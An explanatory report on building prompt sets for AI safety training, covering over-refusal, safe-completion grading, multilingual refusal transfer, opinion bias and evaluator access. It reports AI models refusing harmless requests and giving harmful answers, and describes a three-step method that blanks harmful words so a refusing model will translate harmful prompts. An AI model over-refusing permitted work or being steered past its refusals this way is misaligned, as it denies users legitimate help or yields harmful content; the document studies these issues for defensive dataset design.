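However, removing refusals from the training answers may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, a 2024 paper, reports that over-refusal also increased under a safety training method that used no refusal examples. Harmful prompts can make a model overcautious whatever the answers look like, so a curator still needs borderline prompts.

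### Grading the safety of the answer

Sorting prompts into ones to refuse and ones to answer works badly when the same information has good and bad uses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's o3. When a user asked in technical language for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition from 25 metres away, o3 gave full details. o3 refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information requested was the same.

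OpenAI replaced this approach with safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. For each answer to a safety-related prompt, one grade s measures how well it complies with the safety policy and another, h, measures how much it helps. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. A complete answer to the fireworks question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, and multiplying the two gives a reward of 0.1. General advice about standards and manufacturers' data might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, while a bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of only 0.1. A full answer to the balloon question scores 1 on both, so the same formula discourages over-refusal without anyone labelling the prompt.

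The formula's results depend heavily on the two graders. If the safety grader gave the complete fireworks answer 0.7 instead of 0.1, that answer would earn more than the general advice. If a bare refusal scored zero for helpfulness, it would earn no more than a severely harmful answer. Training encourages the model to refuse well only if the helpfulness grader rewards good refusals.

OpenAI compared the two approaches on otherwise matched models, with the same amount of safety training and the same other data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, safe-completion training improved safety when the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same for clearly harmless or malicious requests. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

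People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe, but it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime.

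*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a move in safety research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. This makes the ratio of prompts to refuse and to answer matter less, because grades can distinguish many degrees of help. The mix still matters, though, because a model that rarely trains on ambiguous requests gets little practice at giving the safe part of an answer. More careful grading also doesn't always eliminate over-refusal, and OpenAI's trait-trained model, for example, refused more often.

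### Over-refusal in current models

Recent models do well on standard tests of over-refusal, but the balance between refusing and answering still shifts from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still commonly gave harmless answers to harmful requests.

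Results also vary by subject within one model, so a single over-refusal rate can hide problems in particular subjects. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Mythos 5 had very low over-refusal overall, but Anthropic found that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models.

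OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The right response then depends on the user as well as the request, so a training set for this behaviour would need to include the same request from both flagged and unflagged users.

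Some refusals come from classifiers that are separate from the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that before Claude Fable 5 launched, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw requests pass to the older Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic uses the classifiers to block risky requests in these fields and acknowledges that they also block some harmless ones. Changing the training prompts wouldn't unblock those requests, so a curator should test the model with the classifiers both on and off.

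### Adjusting the shares step by step

No published ratio will suit every model, because the starting model, the grades and the users all differ. A curator can find a workable one by trial:

1. Set a limit for each error, with stricter limits where an unsafe answer could do serious harm.
2. Choose starting shares. For supervised fine-tuning, safety prompts could make up 2–5% of the set, the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues. Within that part, equal numbers to refuse and to answer are a reasonable start. Most of those to answer should be borderline prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones.
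3. Check the grades before training. Take some prompts of each kind, and see whether a needless refusal scores below a helpful answer and an unsafe answer below a good refusal.
4. Train the model and measure both errors on new prompts, separately for each topic and format. Reinforcement learning results vary, so average several late checkpoints, as OpenAI did.
5. Change one share, keep the answers and grading rules the same, and repeat. If the size of the set is fixed, take the space from ordinary prompts so that the other safety prompts stay as they are.

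The tests need to be large enough to show a difference. A drop in over-refusal from 5% to 3% is only about 1.1 standard errors with XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 borderline prompts, the same drop is about 2.3 standard errors. A curator who wants to detect changes of this size in each topic needs about 1,000 prompts per topic.

In the invented example below, questions about poisons make up a tenth of the borderline test prompts. The team's limits are 2% for unsafe answers and 5% for over-refusal on any topic.

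| Run | Change | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal, all topics | Over-refusal, poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting shares | 1.5% | 6% | 40% |
| 2 | More harmless prompts about cooking | 1.5% | 6% | 39% |
| 3 | More borderline prompts about poisons | 1.7% | 3% | 12% |
| 4 | Same prompts, corrected grades | 1.7% | 2% | 4% |

After the third run, the overall refusal rate looks acceptable, but the model still refuses one in eight harmless questions about poisons. Adding more of these questions might help a little, but the team reads the graded answers instead and finds that the judge gives high marks for refusing worried parents. Correcting those grades brings the refusal rate for this topic within its limit.

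By then, the team has used the test results to make three decisions, so the final figures are probably somewhat optimistic. It should check the chosen model once more on prompts not used in the adjustments.

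## Checking a prompt set for languages, cultures and opinions

A good overall refusal rate can hide a problem with questions about poisons or with a whole language. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used only English examples to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests. The model then gave harmful answers to almost none of their English test prompts, but to 19.8% of the Slovenian ones.

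A curator should check which languages appear in the prompts, which topics and situations they cover, and whose opinions the answers express. A set can pass one check and fail another. It might include 40 languages but describe only American laws and websites, or describe local disputes in detail while the judge model rewards one side's view. Adding prompts from an underrepresented culture can correct the mix of languages and situations, but the same judge still grades the answers, so the opinions that training rewards may not change.

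### What public prompt sets contain

The visitors to a few websites influence many training sets through public chat logs. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) measured the languages in four public sets, counting a user's message and the chatbot's reply as one turn.

| Share of turns | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |
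| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Open Assistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |

English is the most common language in every set, but the second most common varies. *ShareChat* (2025) describes a newer collection of chatbot conversations in which English makes up 61.8%, Japanese is second at 18.0%, and no other language reaches 3%. The differences probably depend on who happened to find and use each service.

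Each language's share of a prompt set is more informative than the number of languages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) counts more than 150 languages in its million conversations. Zhao and colleagues count 65 in the same set, probably because they used different software and ignored languages with 100 prompts or fewer. Even under their stricter rule, a language could be counted with 101 prompts, or about 0.004% of WildChat's turns.

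WildChat's users connected most often from the United States (21.6%), Russia (15.6%) and China (10.0%). None of the nine places that Zhao and colleagues list is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China at the time, so a free site that required no account may have been especially attractive there.

WildChat's topics are uneven too. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of opening prompts asked for help with writing and similar tasks, while 6.7% concerned code. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of all user turns as toxic, and 88.5% of those were sexual, so all other kinds of toxic content made up only about 0.7% of turns. A curator who picked harmful prompts from WildChat at random would therefore get mostly sexual ones.

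The logs contain little information about the people who wrote the prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's users are anonymous, and that heavy users are more prominent there than in a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in the number of conversations late in a larger version of WildChat. A curator should cap the number of prompts from any one address, because otherwise a few people could have written most of the prompts in a small language.

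PRISM, by contrast, comes with a profile of every participant. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person for six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. But all the participants spoke English, the only language PRISM covers, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

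PRISM also shows how much the topics depend on who writes the prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted which ones people raised. About 11% of these tests gave a significant result, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. For example, people born outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The instructions affected topics more widely, changing how often 21 of the 22 came up. A curator who wants different topics can therefore recruit different people, but changing the instructions may work faster.

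Newer preference data is less dominated by English. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66% of comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagreed. The French government runs a site that collects prompts and votes in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes plans to gather tens of thousands of each in other European languages. The site's organisers may later let users state broad facts about themselves, which anyone would need to check whether the voters resemble French speakers in general.

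### How far refusal training in English carries over

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether a developer needs refusal examples in every language. They started with two Llama models that other people had modified to remove refusals, by deleting the internal signal behind them. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer, with 2,889 examples in each training language. The table gives the average share of harmful answers in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, the six languages for which the models had probably seen the least text.

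| Languages in training | Examples | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| English and five other widely used languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers from both models. The researchers conclude that English isn't enough. This fits the larger model's result, but the smaller model did better with English alone than with all twelve languages. The larger model's result is also hard to interpret, because the full set had twelve times as many examples. Spreading 2,889 examples over the twelve languages would show whether variety or quantity made the difference.

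English looks even more useful when each language gets the same number of examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model on one language at a time. It gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Latvian prompts after training in English, compared with 8.1% after training in Latvian. The Latvian-trained model also gave harmful answers to 35% of the English prompts. The model presumably already understood English much better, so it learned more from each English example.

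However, the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language after training on English alone. The share of replies in the right language fell by almost 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A curator should record the language of each reply as well as its safety, because a refusal in English may be useless to the person who asked. The starting models may also have kept traces of Meta's original safety training, which would make refusals easier to restore than to teach from scratch.

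How well safety training carries over to other languages also depends on the model and the test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models received safety training only in languages with plenty of training text. On one multilingual test, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 1.16% of prompts and Qwen3-8B to 5.88%. On another test, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 23.39%. A developer who reuses a prompt set that worked for one model could therefore get a much less safe result from another.

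The prospects look worse for languages with very little text online. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the internal activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For English, they subtracted the average activations on safe prompts from those on harmful prompts, which gave a direction r_en associated with refusal. They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili to get r_other, and calculated

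retained share = (r_en · r_other) / (r_en · r_en)

A result of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language move the activations as far along the English direction as English ones do. For literal translations, the result was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language reported in detail, and negative in six of them; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit the local culture changed these figures by only a few percentage points, so the language mattered far more than the cultural detail.

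Oppong and colleagues did not measure whether the models refused. A model could use a different internal signal to refuse in Hausa, so a low retained share doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsafe. The result is a good reason to test these languages directly, but it doesn't show how often the models fail in them.

Changing the language can also make a model more cautious. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes tests in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Models refused less often in the local language when the prompt gave them a local identity, but more often when they had to describe the local population as observers. A curator can't correct both with a single change to the share of prompts the model should refuse, and needs to test harmful and borderline prompts separately in each language.

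### Translated prompts and locally written ones

Translation changes the language of a prompt but usually keeps its situation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists accurately translated prompts that still depend on American concepts, such as a request in Bengali for someone's US Social Security number. Translation quality had only a modest effect on safety there, so better translation probably wouldn't close the safety gap between languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated benchmark also inherits its categories of harm from the English original. Its own prompts use 25 categories for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

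Tests of political bias have the same problem. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, found that a standard version of such a test detected the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while versions set in non-Western countries revealed religious and colonial disputes instead. A curator who balanced a prompt set between the American left and right might think it politically neutral even though it left those disputes out.

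People who live with such disputes can supply the missing situations. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts. The writers labelled each harm as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local. In one local prompt, a writer asked in Filipino why the Badjao, an indigenous group long excluded from Philippine schools, shouldn't get an education. A classifier without information about the Badjao could easily miss the harm. Local prompts made up 34% of the set, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, though writers in different languages may have applied the labels differently.

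The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model in six of the languages. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms also helped with local ones, but less. Local prompts can therefore be useful beyond the culture they came from.

In this experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 human-written prompts per language and had a model rephrase them to make more. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Native speakers decided what the prompts were about but had no say in which answers the model learned from. Their absence from the grading may do little damage when almost everyone agrees that an answer is harmful, but it matters more when a prompt asks for an opinion.

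Hiring native speakers for dozens of languages is expensive, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, automated the work. Asking a well-aligned model to translate a harmful request often fails, because the model refuses. Their software avoids this in three steps:

1. A model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance".
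2. It translates the remaining text, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful terms, harmless ones, or the names of local groups, events and institutions.

This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones. They include harmless near-copies of harmful requests, which a curator can use to limit over-refusal. For a separate test set, the researchers expanded 200 other prompts into up to 60 languages. The table gives, for five of the eight open models they tested, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

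| Model | Original English | Translated | With local details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo would have seemed perfectly safe on these prompts if tested only in English, while Llama did worst in English. An English score can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety in other languages.

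Adding local details to prompts lowered the average failure rate for seven of the eight models, but Neuwinger and colleagues still recommend it because some attacks worked only in the localised version. The averages also may not be a fair comparison, since the software kept a local version only where a local name fitted the prompt.

The method can't add situations that are missing from the original English prompts. Its local knowledge also comes from models. Gemma 4 wrote a summary of each language's culture, and Gemini checked it. Safety experts covering 11 of the languages reviewed a sample and rated the prompts about 4.4 out of 5 for both naturalness and cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A curator who used the prompts labeled harmless without further checks might teach the model to answer requests that local readers consider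 dangerous.

### Where a model's opinions come from

A dataset can change a model's opinions even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced these changes in *Value Drifts*. They took 550 PRISM questions on 11 contested subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and put them to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at many points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality.

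They used SFT to train the same base models on either the English part of WildChat or Alpaca, a set of model-written tasks produced with the Self-Instruct method. Training on WildChat raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. This probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised support for immigration by 0.15.

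The answers in the two datasets lean the same way as the trained models. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. GPT-3.5 wrote most of WildChat's answers, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that its tendency not to take sides explains the result. But the prompts also differ, since WildChat contains real users' discussions of their opinions, while Alpaca consists mainly of tasks. The comparison shows that the choice of dataset affects a model's opinions, but not whether the prompts or the answers are responsible. Having one model answer both sets of prompts would help separate their effects.

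Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, which usually changed their stances less than SFT had. Most of the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressed similar values and differed mainly in style, so they gave the models little signal about which opinions to favour. Some changes were still substantial. With one training method, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

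In a further experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only which answers training favoured. They had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When DPO training favoured the supporting answers, the probability of support for immigration rose by 0.53. When it favoured the opposing ones, the model moved partway towards opposition. The prompts were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the models moved in opposite directions. PPO, an RL method that penalises distance from the starting model, barely changed the stances in either case until the researchers weakened the penalty.

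### Opinion mixes from 0 to 100%

Real datasets mix opinions in varying proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the proportion matters. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those where the majority answers of two groups differed. This left 200 questions that divided people by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They set some aside, wrote 25 rewordings of each of the others, and paired these with the two groups' answers. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

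They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both in either order. They then calculated

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

If 70% of the training answers came from group 1 and the trained model agreed with that group 85% of the time, training amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The table shows the average amplification across the three models and three ways of dividing people into groups.

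| Training | Questions covered in training | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, division and training method. Part of this amplification comes from counting only the model's most likely answer, so a model that gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30% counts as choosing the first every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, the amplification shrank, especially for SFT, but didn't disappear. When they trained the models to reason before answering, agreement stayed close to the proportion in the training data.

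The negative figures for the other questions mean that the models shifted towards the group with more answers in training by less than the mix would suggest, not that they moved the opposite way. Most of the shift happened between proportions of 30% and 70%, and more extreme mixes added little. Lopsided answers on one set of questions can therefore change a model's opinions on questions that aren't in the prompts.

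Balancing the data later didn't always remove a model's preference for one group. Another round of SFT with a nearly even mix of answers removed even strong preferences from every Llama model tested. With DPO, models that strongly favoured one group needed a clear majority of answers from the other. Some models that went through both DPO and GRPO never reached equal agreement with the two groups at any mix. A developer who finds a skew late in training may have to go back to SFT to correct it.

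Opinions can also reach a model through prompts that have nothing to do with them. Liu and colleagues took pairs of trained models that favoured opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up some of their teachers' leanings. Students of opposing teachers differed in the expected direction for every training method, subject and student model compared. A curator could read every mathematics prompt in such a set without finding anything political, because the only clue would be which model wrote the answers.

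These experiments cover American groups, small models and multiple-choice questions. They also use each group's majority answer to represent everyone in it, even people who disagree. The percentages may therefore be quite different for free-form advice in other countries. But the researchers kept the same questions when they changed the mix of opinions, so the results show that the same prompts can produce models with very different views.

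### Whether local prompts bring local opinions

Liu and colleagues' results, together with Bhatia and colleagues' reversed labels, support the idea that the answers and grades determine a model's opinions. They don't show what happens when someone adds prompts from another culture and keeps the same judge. To predict that, a curator needs to know whether judges apply the same standards across cultures.

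A judge gets some of its values from the model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differed consistently in their values from those built on Gemma, even when trained on the same amount of data from the same source. New prompts from Kenya or Peru wouldn't remove a preference that the judge inherited from its starting model.

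Judges can also be less reliable in some languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports language bias in every reward model tested. One built on Qwen scored most consistently on Chinese prompts, and the researchers suspect the mix of languages in pretraining is the reason. According to earlier work reviewed in *JuICE* (2026), judges often give middling scores in languages with less training text. Prompts in those languages would give the model being trained little to learn from.

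The answers on offer can be just as limiting, because even a perfectly fair judge can't pick an opinion that none of them expresses. The Community Alignment dataset paper found that models' usual answers to a prompt were too alike for people to express different preferences, so its dataset uses sets of answers deliberately generated to differ from each other.

Prompts in a new language could still bring out local views, which the judge might then reward. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models draw on different cultural contexts when people ask in different languages. But different answers aren't necessarily closer to what local people think. *The Alignment Veto* reports that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the cultural alignment scores of nearly all of the 26 models tested, including some built for Arabic. The tests can't show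 whether the models understood the cultures less well in those languages or were just worse at the languages.

A prompt can also specify a particular view, for example by stating where the user lives and which customs matter to them. This gives the judge a basis for rewarding an answer that respects those customs. It helps only if the judge has enough information about the customs to recognise a good answer, and it doesn't help users who don't mention their customs.

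Local human raters wouldn't settle the matter either. People disagree about answers to identical prompts, so whoever picks the raters also decides whose preferences count. Kirk and colleagues found that 14 people who had asked whether God exists, half of them religious, preferred different answers. In PRISM's American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four on offer. When 100 white participants chose the model instead of a representative group of 100, the average result for the whole sample was better, but non-white participants were worse off.

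The claim that new prompts change only the languages and situations is slightly too strong, since they can also change which answers the model produces. But nothing in this evidence suggests that prompts alone reliably bring in a culture's opinions. A proper test would involve training models on prompts with and without an added culture, using two different judges for each prompt set, and comparing the models' answers with the views of people from that culture.

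Curators can check the judge directly by writing pairs of answers that express different views on the same local question, then asking both the judge and people from that culture to choose between them. They do the same with people from the culture that dominates the data. Suppose the judge agrees with the local raters on 60% of 200 pairs and with the other raters on 75% of another 200. The gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The curators would then need a different judge, clearer instructions in the specification, or human grades for these prompts.

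### Giving a small group more weight

When a group is missing from the data, the cheapest remedy is to give its existing prompts more weight. Suppose a set has 10,000 prompts, and a group that makes up 20% of users wrote only 2% of them. To match the users, the curator gives each group's prompts a weight equal to its share of users divided by its share of prompts:

- The 200 prompts from the small group get a weight of 0.20 / 0.02 = 10.
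- The other 9,800 get a weight of 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82.

In training, this means using the group's prompts about twelve times as often as the others. The cost is that a few prompts now have a large influence. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

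The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 26,530, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 26,530, or about 3,770. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and about equally variable, so the result is only a rough guide to what a model would learn from them.

| Approach | Group's share of training | Effective sample size | Different prompts from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
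| No weights | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Weights of 5 and 1 | 9.3% | about 7,880 | 200 |
| Weights of 10 and 0.82 | 20% | about 3,770 | 200 |
| 2,250 new prompts from the group | 20% | 12,250 | 2,450 |

Only the last approach can add a missing situation. If one in 500 of the group's requests concerns a particular local scam, the 200 prompts will probably not include it, while 2,450 almost certainly will. Giving the existing prompts more weight can't make up for a missing one, and repeating the 200 prompts more often mainly gives the model more chances to memorise the answers.

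A modest weight is still a reasonable stopgap while people write the new prompts. But if the judge is wrong about the group, a weight of 10 makes its mistakes on these prompts count ten times as much, so the curator should check the grades before raising the weights.

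## Who chooses the prompts and who can inspect them

Control over a prompt set depends more on who selects and weights the prompts than on who writes them. Even if contractors or users wrote every prompt, the developer's staff would decide how much weight each one gets. If they gave one group's prompts ten times their normal weight, people in that group would probably never find out.

### Staff, contractors, users and dataset authors

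Laboratory staff set the categories, filters and weights, and write the instructions for everyone else. Contractors choose the wording within an assignment. In the study by Guo and colleagues, workers could attack OpenAI's models however they liked, but OpenAI chose the tasks and the rules for success. Users choose what to ask about, usually without thinking of their questions as training data.

Different people can fill these roles at different stages of the same pipeline. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Contractors wrote 11,295 of its 12,725 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, or 89%. OpenAI's customers supplied all 31,144 prompts for the RL stage. Staff took at most 200 prompts from each customer, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the set.

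People who build public datasets can influence models they don't know about. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were downloading Anthropic's public set of human comparisons about 108,000 times a month in August 2024. The people who build such a set decide which conversations it contains, but anyone who downloads it can drop or reweight conversations.

### Whose conversations reach training

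Users' influence also depends on their settings and contracts. Under terms Anthropic introduced in 2025, people with personal Claude accounts choose whether the company may train on their chats. Anthropic keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree and normally for 30 days if they don't. The terms don't apply to business accounts or to companies that build on Claude. That year, OpenAI trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and it excluded business data by default. If a user who had opted out rated an answer, OpenAI could still train on that conversation.

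These rules protect privacy, but they can also leave some kinds of use underrepresented. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, half of them from businesses, and 200 of the business requests and 20 of the personal ones are long agent tasks. These tasks make up 22% of all requests, but only 4% of those left after the company excludes business data. If users have also opted out for half of the personal agent tasks and a fifth of the other personal requests, the share falls to 2.5%.

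A developer can fill this gap with simulated tasks or with its own staff's work. Either way, employees and models determine what business use looks like in training, without input from the businesses.

### Published specifications and unpublished prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their specifications. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that this lets the public see what a company is trying to do and tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Ideally, he says, all training would be consistent with the specification, which would cover every model, including those used only inside the company. Claude's constitution, however, covers only the mainline production models.

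A specification doesn't show which situations the model was trained on. Nobody could have learned from Claude's constitution, for example, that Anthropic had left the impossible-task environments out of Mythos 5's training. Publishing the prompts would have made that gap easier to find.

Developers have good reasons to keep some prompts private. The prompts may contain users' personal messages, and attackers could search them for situations the training missed. Companies also want to protect their methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly.

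System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, usually describe training data in broad terms. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists five sources without giving the share of each: public web pages, data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations from users who agreed to their use in training, and data generated by Anthropic.

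European law requires more disclosure, but not of the prompts themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment. Developers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and whether they used AI-generated data. They must name large public datasets but can describe smaller ones in general terms. An alignment prompt set is tiny compared with a web crawl, so a developer could comply without naming it.

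Some open releases disclose much more. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 releases include the training examples themselves, so outsiders can count how many came from WildChat. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but not its full set of alignment prompts, so outsiders can test those models but can't check which prompts they were trained on.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
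|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether a behaviour was intended | Which situations training covered |
| Types of data source | Whether user chats or model-written data were used | Topics, and how common each one was |
| Prompts | Topics, languages, repeats and gaps | Which answers training rewarded |
| Prompts, answers, judge, code and starting model | How the result changes when they alter one part | Why staff made their choices |

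### Public influence on principles and prompts

Public consultation has mostly dealt with principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Staff on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, merged similar proposals and reworded the popular ones as principles that a judge model could apply. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic.

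The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. However, participants voted on the principles but not the prompts. One of their principles favoured answers that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. Anthropic controlled how many prompts involved a disability, which affects how much a model learns from that principle.

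Other projects, including compar:IA and PRISM, collect prompts from the public. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote or rated messages for Open Assistant. These projects give developers a wider range of situations to draw on, but developers don't have to use the prompts. The public would have more influence if a fixed share of the training set were reserved for its prompts and developers had to report which ones they removed.

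### What outside evaluators can see

Some evaluators who gained inside access at OpenAI in autumn 2026 can see at least part of its training prompts. This is a recent change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes access mainly to early models, some evaluation results and, for several organisations, the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI also reviewed and approved what evaluators published. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, drew on access to the most capable internal models at four companies. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received versions of the model, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, and OpenAI still had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

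In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow assessors to receive "training and evaluation data" when their work needs it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will see relevant training data and records of changes made to the training. METR will see records of the model's attempts at tasks in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Such records normally begin with the prompt. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the model's internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

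The fourth organisation, Transluce, is a nonprofit research laboratory. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access starting in early December, including access to many transcripts from earlier training runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

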